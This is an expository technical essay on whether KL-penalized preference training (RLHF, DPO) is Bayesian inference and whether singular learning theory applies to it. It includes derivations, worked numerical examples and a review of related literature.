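# KL-penalized preference training as Bayesian inference, and whether singular learning theory applies to it

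## What are the training methods and the Bayesian ideas at issue?

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. The model can already write fluent text, and its developers adjust it to give the kind of response people prefer. The best-known methods raise a reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argued that this is a form of Bayesian inference, the statistical procedure for revising probabilities using evidence. Singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, describes how Bayesian inference behaves in models such as neural networks. Whether the theory applies to preference training depends on what the training does and on what the word "Bayesian" describes in it.

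### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model takes a prompt x and produces a response y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives π(y|x), the probability of that response to that prompt. So the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to each prompt.

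Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains systems by rewarding their actions. In this field, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a policy. Researchers also call a language model a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that standard preference training is much simpler than the usual setting. A robot's action changes the situation it faces next, whereas a language model's response does not affect which prompt comes next, and the entire response receives a single score.

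The policy depends on the network's parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them. Here w stands for all the weights and π_w for the policy they produce.

Before preference training, developers usually train a network to predict a large body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They keep a frozen copy of the result as the reference policy, π_ref. The policy under training starts out identical to this copy and then moves away from it.

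### From preference pairs to a trained model

Each comparison in the data consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that made the method famous. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt by quality. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so the labels are fairly noisy.

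People no longer supply most of these judgments. Lambert reports in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that a strong language model picks the preferred response in most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods. The data for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, instead pair a preferred response from a large model with a rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family.

Two routes lead from such pairs to a trained policy. The older one begins with a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number r(x,y). Its training rests on an assumption about how labelers choose, the Bradley–Terry model, according to which a labeler prefers y to y′ with probability

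σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

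Giving each response a single score simplifies human judgment. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that people's preferences can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no single score per response can reproduce. Such scores still predict preferences tolerably well. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted about 72% of the choices of labelers whose data they were trained on and about 70% of the choices of other labelers, which is close to the rate at which the labelers agreed with one another.

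In the final step, reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes w to make high-scoring responses more probable. The procedure from comparisons to final policy is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a newer method introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in the paper of the same name, fits the policy to the same pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. For each pair, DPO compares how much the policy has raised the probability of the preferred response, relative to π_ref, with how much it has raised that of the rejected one, and trains the policy to make the first increase larger than the second. The loss has the form of a likelihood. DPO is simple and takes little compute, and developers have used it or its variants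 in many well-known models, including Llama 3 Instruct.

Plain DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, many of which other models may have written, so it gets no feedback on the responses the policy itself generates midway through training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for this stage of training, gives this lack of feedback as its reason for preferring reinforcement learning against a reward model.

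### The KL-penalized objective

Both routes aim at the same target. Reinforcement learning pursues it explicitly, and DPO has it built in. The aim is to find the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x,y)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) || π_ref(·|x))],

where E stands for an average, the prompts x come from a training set, and the responses y come from π itself.

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second term penalizes the policy for departing from the reference policy, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions p and q, KL(p||q) is the average of log(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The order matters because, with the policy as p and the reference policy as q, the divergence is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response the reference policy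 would never produce, but finite if the policy only drops some of the reference policy's responses. The KL coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of divergence.

For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half.

| Probability of A | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
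|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

With β = 1, the best of these four policies gives B about a quarter of the probability, and always choosing A is worse than not training at all. With β = 0.1, the penalty for divergence is small enough that always choosing A is the best of the four.

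Training software estimates the divergence from sampled responses, because real models have too many possible responses to sum over. It does this by comparing the log-probabilities that the policy and the frozen copy give to the same tokens.

Korbak and colleagues stress that without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all of its probability on the highest-reward response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. In practice, this collapse makes the text repetitive and less fluent. Rafailov and colleagues add a second reason for the penalty, which does depend on the reward being imperfect. A reward model is accurate only for responses like those it has learned from, so a policy that produces very different responses can get high scores for bad text. The penalty is a crude defence against this. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement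 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it limits the damage that a faulty reward can do but does not correct the reward itself.

### Where the objective stands today

The formula is still the textbook statement of the problem, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it in essentially this form. But practice has changed in two ways that affect how widely conclusions about the formula apply.

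The first change is to the reward. For mathematics and programming, a short program can often check whether an answer is right, so no reward model is needed. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) calls training on such verifiable rewards the dominant way to improve a model's reasoning, and gives the same KL-penalized objective for it, with r equal to 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the practical appeal is that when a program can check the answers to every prompt, there is no noisy reward model to mislead the training. Reward models are still used where no such check exists. *Rufus-Air* uses one for open-ended quality, and the developers of the Chinese model GLM-5 combine reward models with fixed rules for general conversation.

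None of this affects the mathematics, which takes the reward as given. The second change is that many recent recipes leave out the KL penalty, and this does affect the mathematics. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the developers removed the penalty from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". In *Lecture 10*, Lambert describes it as disappearing from recipes for agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with tools. His own team found that, for an agent that works in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and the team settled on β = 0. He thinks dropping the penalty makes sense because a program that checks answers is much harder for a policy to exploit than a reward model is.

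The Bayesian description applies only to training with a KL penalty, whatever the source of the reward, and a growing share of training has no such penalty. Lambert has the same reservation about the mathematics.

### Bayes' rule, and what a posterior is a distribution over

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which gives the probability of each possibility before the evidence comes in. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given possibility is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to 1, which yields the posterior, the probabilities after the evidence:

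posterior ∝ prior × likelihood.

A commuter at a bus stop is not sure whether today is a public holiday. She gives the holiday timetable a 20% chance and the ordinary one 80%. The probability that a bus comes within any ten minutes is 0.9 on the ordinary timetable and 0.3 on the holiday one. Ten minutes pass without a bus, which has a likelihood of 0.1 on the ordinary timetable and 0.7 on the holiday one. Multiplying each timetable's initial probability by its likelihood gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Dividing by their sum, 0.22, gives the holiday timetable a probability of about 64%.

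The commuter now has one distribution over hypotheses (which timetable is in force) and another over outcomes (whether a bus will come in the next ten minutes). She gets the second from the first by averaging the two timetables' predictions. The chance of a bus has dropped from 78% to 52%.

Bayes' rule also applies to outcomes when there is no uncertainty about hypotheses. Suppose a friend takes the 8:00 bus and the 8:20 bus equally often, and finds a seat one time in five on the first and four times in five on the second. If she texts that she has a seat, the rule gives an 80% chance that she is on the 8:20. This is a posterior over which bus she took this morning, and the assumed chance of finding a seat on each bus stays the same.

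For a language model, the outcomes are responses y and the hypotheses are settings of the parameters w. A posterior over responses is a distribution over texts that one model might write, while a posterior over parameters is a distribution over networks, each of which is a complete policy with its own distribution over texts. Because the two posteriors are defined on different spaces, a theorem about one need not hold for the other.

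Korbak and colleagues show that if the reference policy is the prior and the reward is the evidence, the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective is the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof and traces the idea to earlier work that treats controlling a system as an inference problem. DPO adds a second Bayesian element because its loss is a likelihood for preference labels, with w as the unknown.

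Singular learning theory studies Bayesian posteriors over the parameters of models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings can give the same predictions. It relates how the posterior concentrates as the data grow to the geometry of the best-fitting parameters, which is summarized by a number called the learning coefficient. Preference training also has a Bayesian description, which raises the question of whether the theory applies to it.

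## Why is the optimal KL-penalized policy a Bayesian posterior?

For almost any reward and reference policy, an exact formula gives the best policy under the KL-penalized objective, and it has the form of Bayes' rule. Rafailov and colleagues prove this in an appendix with a few lines of algebra.

### Solving the objective

Take one prompt x. The policy can treat each prompt differently, so the best policy overall is the one that is best for every prompt separately. Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into one average:

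E[r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))].

Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β · E[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)))].

This is almost a KL divergence. The trouble is the denominator, whose values over all responses don't add up to 1. Call their sum Z(x):

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution, the reward-tilted policy:

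π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The denominator is therefore Z(x) · π*(y|x). Z(x) is the same for every response, so it comes out of the average, and the objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π||π*).

The policy π appears only in the second term, which is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise. So the highest possible value is β log Z(x), and only π* reaches it. Every other policy falls short by β times its divergence from π*. In the earlier example with two equally likely responses and rewards of 1 and 0, the formula at β = 1 gives the better response a probability of e/(e + 1), or 0.73. That row of the table is therefore optimal among all policies, including those the table doesn't list.

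A proof by calculus in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) shows that, at the optimum, r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the same for every response. If it were higher for one response than for another, shifting a little probability from the second to the first would raise the objective.

The proof assumes that β is positive, that Z(x) is finite, and that π can be any distribution. A real network can produce only some distributions, and Korbak and colleagues point out that π* may not be among them.

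### Matching the terms to Bayes' rule

In the formula for π*, the prior is π_ref(y|x), the likelihood is exp(r(x,y)/β), and Z(x) rescales their product, as the sum 0.22 did in the bus stop example. A response that the reference policy would never generate has a prior of zero, so its posterior probability is also zero, however high its reward.

The rule is easiest to see in a comparison of two responses:

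π*(y|x) / π*(y′|x) = [π_ref(y|x) / π_ref(y′|x)] · exp((r(x,y) − r(x,y′))/β).

At β = 1, an advantage of 1 in reward multiplies a response's odds over another by about 2.7. These odds depend only on the difference in rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves π* unchanged, as Rafailov and colleagues prove. This is convenient because preference labels under the Bradley–Terry model don't determine that amount. DPO also relies on terms shared by every response to a prompt cancelling when rewards are subtracted.

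The Bayesian form depends on the direction of the KL penalty. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the solution for the reversed penalty, KL(π_ref||π), where the factor multiplying each reference probability depends on a constant that involves the rewards of all the other responses. That factor can't be a likelihood, because the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis doesn't depend on which other hypotheses are considered. The same paper shows that, with the usual direction, the Bayesian form still holds for several reference policies, and the prior is their weighted geometric mean, normalized to sum to 1.

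### An example with three responses

Suppose someone asks a shop's chatbot when the shop closes. The reference policy usually gives a vague answer, sometimes a correct one, and occasionally a complete one that includes the holiday hours. At β = 1 the calculation is as follows.

| Response | Prior | Reward | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.7 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
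| Correct | 0.2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Complete | 0.1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.74 | 0.37 |

The products add up to Z = 1.98, and dividing each product by Z gives the last column. The complete answer is now the most likely, but only narrowly, because the vague answer started with seven times its probability.

A smaller β gives the reward more weight:

| β | Vague | Correct | Complete | Average reward | KL from reference |
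|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

We can also get the row for β = 0.5 by applying Bayes' rule again to the row for β = 1. If we use 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37 as the new prior, multiply by the same likelihoods (1, 2.72 and 7.39) and rescale, we get 0.09, 0.19 and 0.71. Halving β squares every likelihood, which amounts to counting the same evidence twice. In ordinary inference, the second factor would come from a second observation, but here the developer sets how many times the evidence counts by choosing β. Doubling all the rewards would have the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

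As β grows, every likelihood approaches 1 and the optimal policy approaches the reference policy. As β shrinks towards zero, all the probability goes to the response with the highest reward. If several responses tie, they share the probability in the proportions the reference policy gave them.

### A second derivation, with an "optimality" variable

A likelihood of 7.39 can't be the probability of a yes-or-no event, because probabilities can't exceed 1. This doesn't affect the algebra, which depends only on the ratios between likelihoods. But Korbak and colleagues give a second derivation that starts from an actual event, so its likelihoods can't exceed 1.

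The derivation introduces a variable O that is either 0 or 1, where O = 1 means that the response is "optimal". Its probability rises with the reward:

p(O = 1 | x,y) = exp(r(x,y)/β).

Suppose, for instance, that r is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1. Then exp(r) is that probability. Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior over texts, gives the distribution of the reference policy's texts given that they are inoffensive. In general, the posterior p(y | x, O = 1) is π*.

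Computing this posterior directly would require a sum over all possible responses. Variational inference avoids the sum by taking a distribution that is easy to sample from, here the policy π, and adjusting it until it is close to the posterior. It begins with the log-probability of the evidence, rewritten as an average over π:

log p(O = 1 | x) = log E[exp(r(x,y)/β) · π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x)].

The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Therefore

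log p(O = 1 | x) ≥ E[r(x,y)]/β − KL(π||π_ref).

The right-hand side is the KL-penalized objective divided by β. Statisticians call this an evidence lower bound because it never exceeds the log-probability of the evidence. The gap between the two sides is KL(π||π*), so raising the objective brings the policy closer to the posterior.

Rewards must be zero or negative because exp(r/β) is the probability that O = 1, and a positive reward would make it greater than 1. Levine (2018) explains in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that this is a mild restriction. If the rewards have an upper bound, subtracting it from all of them makes every reward zero or negative without changing the optimal policy. In the shop example, subtracting 2 gives the three answers probabilities of 0.14, 0.37 and 1 of being optimal. If the rewards have no upper bound, subtracting a constant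 can't make them all zero or negative.

Levine also notes that one can drop O and work with the unnormalized factor exp(r/β), as the first derivation does. The reward then needs no upper bound, but Z(x) must still be finite. Suppose the reference policy writes a response of k words with probability 1/2^k, and the reward is k. At β = 1 the terms of Z(x) are (e/2)^k, which grow with length, so the sum is infinite and there is no best policy. Limiting the response length keeps the sum finite.

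The choice of constant affects the posterior given O = 0 but not the posterior given O = 1. *Weber–Fechner law in temporal difference learning derived from control as inference* uses both. In the shop example, a policy conditioned on failure never writes the complete answer if the constant is 2, but writes it 7% of the time if the constant is 3. The reward alone therefore doesn't determine the probability of success.

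These probabilities also make it possible to sample from π* without training. A sampler draws a response from the reference policy, keeps it with probability p(O = 1 | x,y), and otherwise tries again. Of 1,000 drafts in the shop example, it would keep about 95 vague, 74 correct and 100 complete answers, the same proportions as in the row for β = 1. Korbak and colleagues therefore group training with filtering and other methods that adjust a model's output as it writes, as different ways to approximate a posterior.

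### Where the idea comes from

The idea is older than language models. According to *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, Cooper and Shachter were among the first to turn control problems into inference problems, by replacing the reward with a random variable. The version closest to preference training is in Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006). In it, a system moves at random between states when left alone. A controller may change the probabilities of the moves, but incurs a cost equal to the KL divergence from the uncontrolled behavior. The best probabilities are the uncontrolled ones multiplied by exp(−v), where v is the cost still to come from the next state. This is the same formula as for the optimal KL-penalized policy, with the uncontrolled system as the reference policy and negative cost as the reward.

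Two years later, Todorov's *General duality between optimal control and estimation* matched such problems to estimating a hidden state from measurements. A state's cost corresponds to the negative log probability of a binary measurement, which resembles the later optimality variable. The costs are never negative, which is the same restriction as requiring rewards to be at most zero. Todorov also found that only some control problems have a counterpart in estimation. In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) recast Todorov's problems as minimizing a KL divergence. This let them apply standard approximate inference methods to a block-stacking task and a cooperative game, including cases too complex to solve exactly.

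Levine brought this work together under the name "control as inference" and described a problem that doesn't arise in plain text generation. If an action has random consequences, conditioning on success changes the probabilities of both the actions and their consequences. An agent that plans with this posterior behaves as if it could influence random outcomes, and takes risks it shouldn't. To prevent this, Levine holds the environment's probabilities fixed and optimizes only the policy, which is again a form of variational inference.

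The optimal policy matches the posterior exactly when a language model writes a response on its own, because the next state is always the text so far plus the chosen token. The match is no longer exact for an agent that calls a search engine with unpredictable results, if the posterior covers the whole transcript. That posterior would give extra probability to transcripts in which the search happened to go well, but a policy can't change the odds of what a given query returns.

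### Is inference the right description?

Korbak and colleagues go beyond the mathematics and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. They note that the policy collapses without the penalty, and would do so even with a perfect reward and a search through every possible response. Reinforcement learning is designed to find the best action, whereas a language model is supposed to represent a range of texts. That range is useful because a model's probabilities can show how uncertain it is, and because some methods get better answers by sampling several and comparing them.

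However, whether collapse is a defect depends on the task. Someone who asks for the closing time wants the complete answer every time, and the authors concede that one could argue the same for translation and summarization. Where variety matters, a developer could reward it directly. Staying close to the reference policy preserves whatever variety that policy had, which may not be the kind users want.

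The paper also considers an obvious reply, that the penalty can be made part of the reward. Training would then maximize the average of r − β log(π/π_ref), as it would with any other reward. But this reward depends on the policy's own probabilities, so it changes as the policy learns. The paper accepts the redescription as correct but holds that it gives no reason for choosing that particular reward.

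Their last argument is that reinforcement learning without a target distribution makes text degenerate, while methods that fit a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. Their example is Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes KL(π*||π_w) instead of KL(π_w||π*) and achieves comparable results. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, generalizes the point and treats RLHF as a special case of matching a distribution. The first claim has held up less well than the second. Recipes such as GLM-5's now omit the KL penalty, so training without it does not always ruin a model.

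The more lasting benefit of the Bayesian view is that it separates choosing a target from reaching it. If a trained model behaves badly, either the target was wrong or the training failed to reach it, and the two faults need different fixes. The target also does not have to involve exp(r/β). To stop a model from swearing, for example, Korbak and colleagues suggest giving every response that contains a curse zero probability and rescaling the probabilities of the rest, which is ordinary conditioning on the response containing no curses.

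They admit that the view offers little help in choosing settings such as β and has yet to explain the observation that average reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the reference policy. The formula for π* partly explains this pattern. In the shop example, the gain in reward divided by the square root of the divergence stays between 0.95 and 1.11 for every β in the table. But the table covers only optimal policies, while the observation concerns policies in the middle of training, which need not be optimal for any β.

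### One scheme for three methods

Fan extends the separation between target and method to other ways of adapting a language model. Fan's first step constructs a target distribution, usually a Gibbs posterior, which is a prior multiplied by exp(−loss) and normalized. For KL-penalized training, the loss is −r/β. The second step, projection, finds the distribution closest to the target among those a network can produce.

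| Method | Target | How the network approaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The distribution that the example answers come from | Training makes the examples as probable as possible |
| In-context learning | Predictions averaged over a posterior on possible tasks | Earlier training on many tasks; the weights stay fixed during use |
| KL-penalized training | The reward-tilted policy | Training on responses weighted by exp(r/β), or reinforcement learning |

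In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In Fan's account, the model has an implicit prior over tasks, the examples are evidence, and the model's answer averages over the tasks that remain plausible. Supervised fine-tuning is simpler because its target is the distribution the examples came from. KL-penalized training amounts to supervised fine-tuning on a target that the developer designs through the reward.

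Suppose the reference policy in the shop example writes 100 answers, and a network trains on them with weights of 1 for the 70 vague ones, 2.72 for the 20 correct ones and 7.39 for the 10 complete ones. The distribution that best fits this weighted data gives the three kinds of answer probabilities of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37, which is the optimal policy at β = 1. The method works poorly if good responses are rare in the sample, because a few examples then carry nearly all the weight. At β = 0.1, a complete answer would count about 22,000 times as much as a correct one. Fan concludes that some supervised training beforehand is practically unavoidable to get enough good responses in the samples.

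The weighted method minimizes KL(π*||π_w), while the KL-penalized objective minimizes KL(π_w||π*). If the network can represent π* exactly, both have the same optimum. If it can't, their optima can differ, because KL(π*||π_w) is large when the network gives too little probability to responses that are likely under π*, whereas KL(π_w||π*) is large when the network produces responses that are very unlikely under π*. Fan claims only that the methods share targets and forms of update, and tests some consequences on small models.

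The posterior in this scheme is over tasks for in-context learning and over responses for KL-penalized training. The weights appear only in the projection step, which searches for the single value of w that best fits the target and assigns no probabilities to other values.

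## How much of ordinary Bayesian inference is in this posterior, and do trained models reach it?

Any policy π that can write the same responses as π_ref has the form of a posterior for some reward, even a policy that insults its users. If the reward is β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the formula for π* gives back π. For π* to be the result of inference in a stronger sense than having this form, its likelihood has to come from evidence.

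### A likelihood without data

The commuter at the bus stop had evidence from waiting ten minutes without a bus, and her likelihoods described how often buses really come. In training against a reward, the reward function is already fixed, and no new observation favors one response over another. The derivation conditions on the optimality variable O being 1, but nobody observes that O = 1. The developer stipulates both the event and its probability.

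Suppose the reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. After subtracting 1, so that no reward is positive, exp(r/β) at β = 1 is 1 for a right answer and 0.37 for a wrong one. So π* is the correct posterior after learning that a response passed a checker that accepts every right answer and 37% of wrong ones. The real checker accepts no wrong answers. The 37% comes from β, which the developer picks to control how far the policy moves, and no data could show that it is inaccurate. This hypothetical error rate vanishes only as β approaches zero. In that limit, π* becomes the reference policy conditioned on a right answer, which is ordinary conditioning on a real event.

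### Gibbs posteriors

Statisticians can update a prior without a likelihood. Suppose the commuter wants to know the median delay of her bus but has no model of how delays vary. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2013) replaces the likelihood with a loss, which here could be |θ − x|, the distance between a candidate median θ and an observed delay x. Updating the prior with a loss gives a Gibbs posterior. This update reduces to Bayes' rule if the loss is a negative log-likelihood.

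Bissiri and colleagues derive the exponential form from two requirements. Updating on one observation and then another must give the same result as updating on both at once, and the new distribution must minimize the expected loss plus a penalty for departing from the prior. They prove that the penalty must then be the KL divergence from the prior. If responses replace θ and the loss is −r/β, the quantity to minimize is the negative of the KL-penalized objective, divided by β.

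This gives a reason for combining a KL penalty with an exponential, but it doesn't make π* a set of beliefs. The median delay is an unknown fact, and each observed delay carries information about it. The model produces a response, and a fixed reward function adds no information about an unknown fact.

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, draw this distinction in general, between a belief posterior, which describes what to believe given a probability model of the data, and a decision posterior, which is a randomized rule for acting. They prove that a Gibbs posterior is an ordinary Bayesian one only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, apart from its scale and a term that depends only on the data. The test is whether exp(−loss), summed over all possible data, gives the same total for every value of the parameter. The loss |θ − x| passes because it corresponds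 to the Laplace distribution. The loss x²/(2σ²), for estimating a spread σ, fails because its total grows with σ.

The optimality variable also passes the test, since the probabilities of O = 1 and O = 0 add up to 1 for every response. But it passes only because someone built the model to pass it. "Decision posterior" is a better description of π*. The reference policy is the default rule, β sets how strongly departures from it are penalized, and the probabilities are how often to give each response. At β = 1 the shop's chatbot gives the vague answer 35% of the time, which doesn't mean that the vague answer has a 35% chance of being the best one.

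Two further results of McAlinn and Takanashi fit preference training well. First, a decision maker who cares only about expected reward randomizes, if at all, only among equally good options, which is why the best policy collapses without a penalty. Second, within a broad family of penalties, only the KL divergence keeps unrelated problems separate. Suppose a prompt contains two unrelated questions, the reference policy answers them independently, and their rewards add. Under a KL penalty, the best policy also answers them independently. If the reward depends on how the answers combine, this argument for the KL penalty no longer applies.

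The normalizing constant also loses its usual meaning. In ordinary inference it is the probability of the data under the model, and statisticians use it to compare models. In the shop example, subtracting 2 from every reward makes it 0.27 and subtracting 3 makes it 0.10, although π* is the same in both cases.

### Uncertainty about the reward

Gibbs updating takes the loss as given. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) object in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that the framework described by Levine also takes rewards as given, although in reinforcement learning the agent usually has to discover them.

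In their example, an agent chooses among several actions over many rounds. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability, and the agent can only find out which by trying it. Each of the other actions gives slightly less than 1. The best plan is to try action 2 once, keep choosing it if the reward is 2, and otherwise switch to action 1.

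The inference framework instead weights each action by the exponential of its average reward, which is 0 for action 2. The probabilities below are for ten actions with equal prior weights and a reward of 0.999 for each of the last eight.

| Action | Actual probability of being best | Inference framework, β = 1 | Inference framework, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 50% | 4% | 0.0005% |
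| 3 to 10 together | 0% | 85% | 89% |

The framework assigns most of its "posterior probability of optimality" to eight actions that are certainly not the best. O'Donoghue and colleagues measure the resulting loss as regret, the reward an agent misses by not knowing the best action from the start. The best plan has an average regret of 1.5. Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis from its beliefs and acts as if it were true, has an average regret of 2. The regret of soft Q-learning, an algorithm from the inference framework, grows at least in proportion to the number of actions.

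Their remedy, K-learning, averages exp(r/β) over the agent's beliefs instead of exponentiating the average reward. At β = 1, this gives action 2 a weight of 3.76, compared with 2.72 for action 1. At β = 0.1, it gives action 2 a probability of 99.9%. The regret is at most 2.2. They acknowledge that the original framework has produced good algorithms for problems where exploration is easy.

In *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) accept the objection and repair the framework by defining optimality as an actual event, in which the best policy reaches a given state and takes a given action there. The agent's beliefs about its environment then determine the probability of this event.

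Tarbouriech and colleagues give the example of a chain of states with a final reward of +1 or −1, each equally likely. Every step carries a small penalty, and the agent can leave at any point without one. Walking partway and then leaving is never the best plan, but an agent that uses exponentiated rewards leaves with probability one half at every state, so the number of attempts it needs to reach the end grows exponentially with the length of the chain. An agent that uses the true probability of optimality leaves with probability one half only at the first state, and needs two attempts on average. Computing that probability is too hard in most problems, so they also derive an approximation, VAPOR, which reaches the end of this chain on the first attempt.

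The objection doesn't affect the algebra for a language model trained against a frozen reward model, because the reward function is then known. Developers discard the uncertainty earlier, when they freeze the reward model. Its scores are estimates from noisy comparisons, and some are much less certain than others. Suppose two responses both score 1, but the data are consistent with true values from 0.9 to 1.1 for the first and from −1 to 3 for the second. The formula for π* treats them alike. A fuller Bayesian treatment would keep a distribution over reward functions and update it on the comparisons.

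K-learning doesn't carry over directly here. Its bonus for uncertain actions helps because the agent then observes the true reward and corrects its beliefs. A frozen reward model doesn't provide that correction, so the same bonus would steer the policy towards responses with the least reliable scores. This objection is weakest when a program checks the answers, because the reward of a finished answer is then certain, although nobody knows which answers will pass until the policy has written them.

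### Why a trained network can miss π*

If the network can't represent π*, maximizing the objective selects the policy with the smallest KL(π_w||π*) among those the network can represent. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) calls this a reverse-KL projection.

Suppose π* gives 49% to each of two good phrasings and 2% to a wrong answer, and the network can represent only two policies. The concentrated policy puts 98% on one good phrasing and 1% on each of the other responses, while the even policy gives each response a third. Training minimizes KL(π_w||π*), which is 0.63 for the concentrated policy and 0.68 for the even one, so it favors the policy that nearly drops a good phrasing. The opposite divergence, KL(π*||π_w), would favor the even policy, at 0.32 against 1.58. Researchers call the direction used in training "mode-seeking" because it can be low even when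 the policy misses some of the likely responses under π*.

Practical algorithms also optimize something slightly different from the KL-penalized objective. Two common ones are PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how much each update can change the policy, and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, which rescales the reward. If right responses earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the gap between them becomes 1.87 when four of eight responses are right and 2.83 when only one is. The same β is therefore a weaker penalty on the harder prompt, and its effective strength changes as the policy improves.

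The penalty also varies. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists differences in its direction, normalization and estimator. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) finds that the simplest way of differentiating the estimated divergence does not enforce the penalty. This method differentiates the log-probabilities of sampled responses but leaves out how changing the policy changes which responses it samples, and the remaining term averages to zero.

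Training can also lack a usable signal. Fan sampled answers to math problems from the open model Qwen3-4B, with its thinking mode on and a limit of 1,024 tokens. In 99.2% of the groups, every response got the same reward, so there was no difference in reward to learn from. Turning thinking off and doubling the limit reduced this share to 60% and raised the share of responses with a readable answer from 0.6% to 85%. The starting weights and training budget were the same both times.

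### Is the loss of variety in the target or in the training?

Models' outputs often become less varied during KL-penalized preference training. An early explanation, which *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) calls plausible, is that the divergence used in training is mode-seeking. *Beyond Mode Collapse* agrees and describes how GRPO reinforces the first high-reward solution it finds and stops exploring others. On this account, the target distribution is more varied than the one the trained model reaches.

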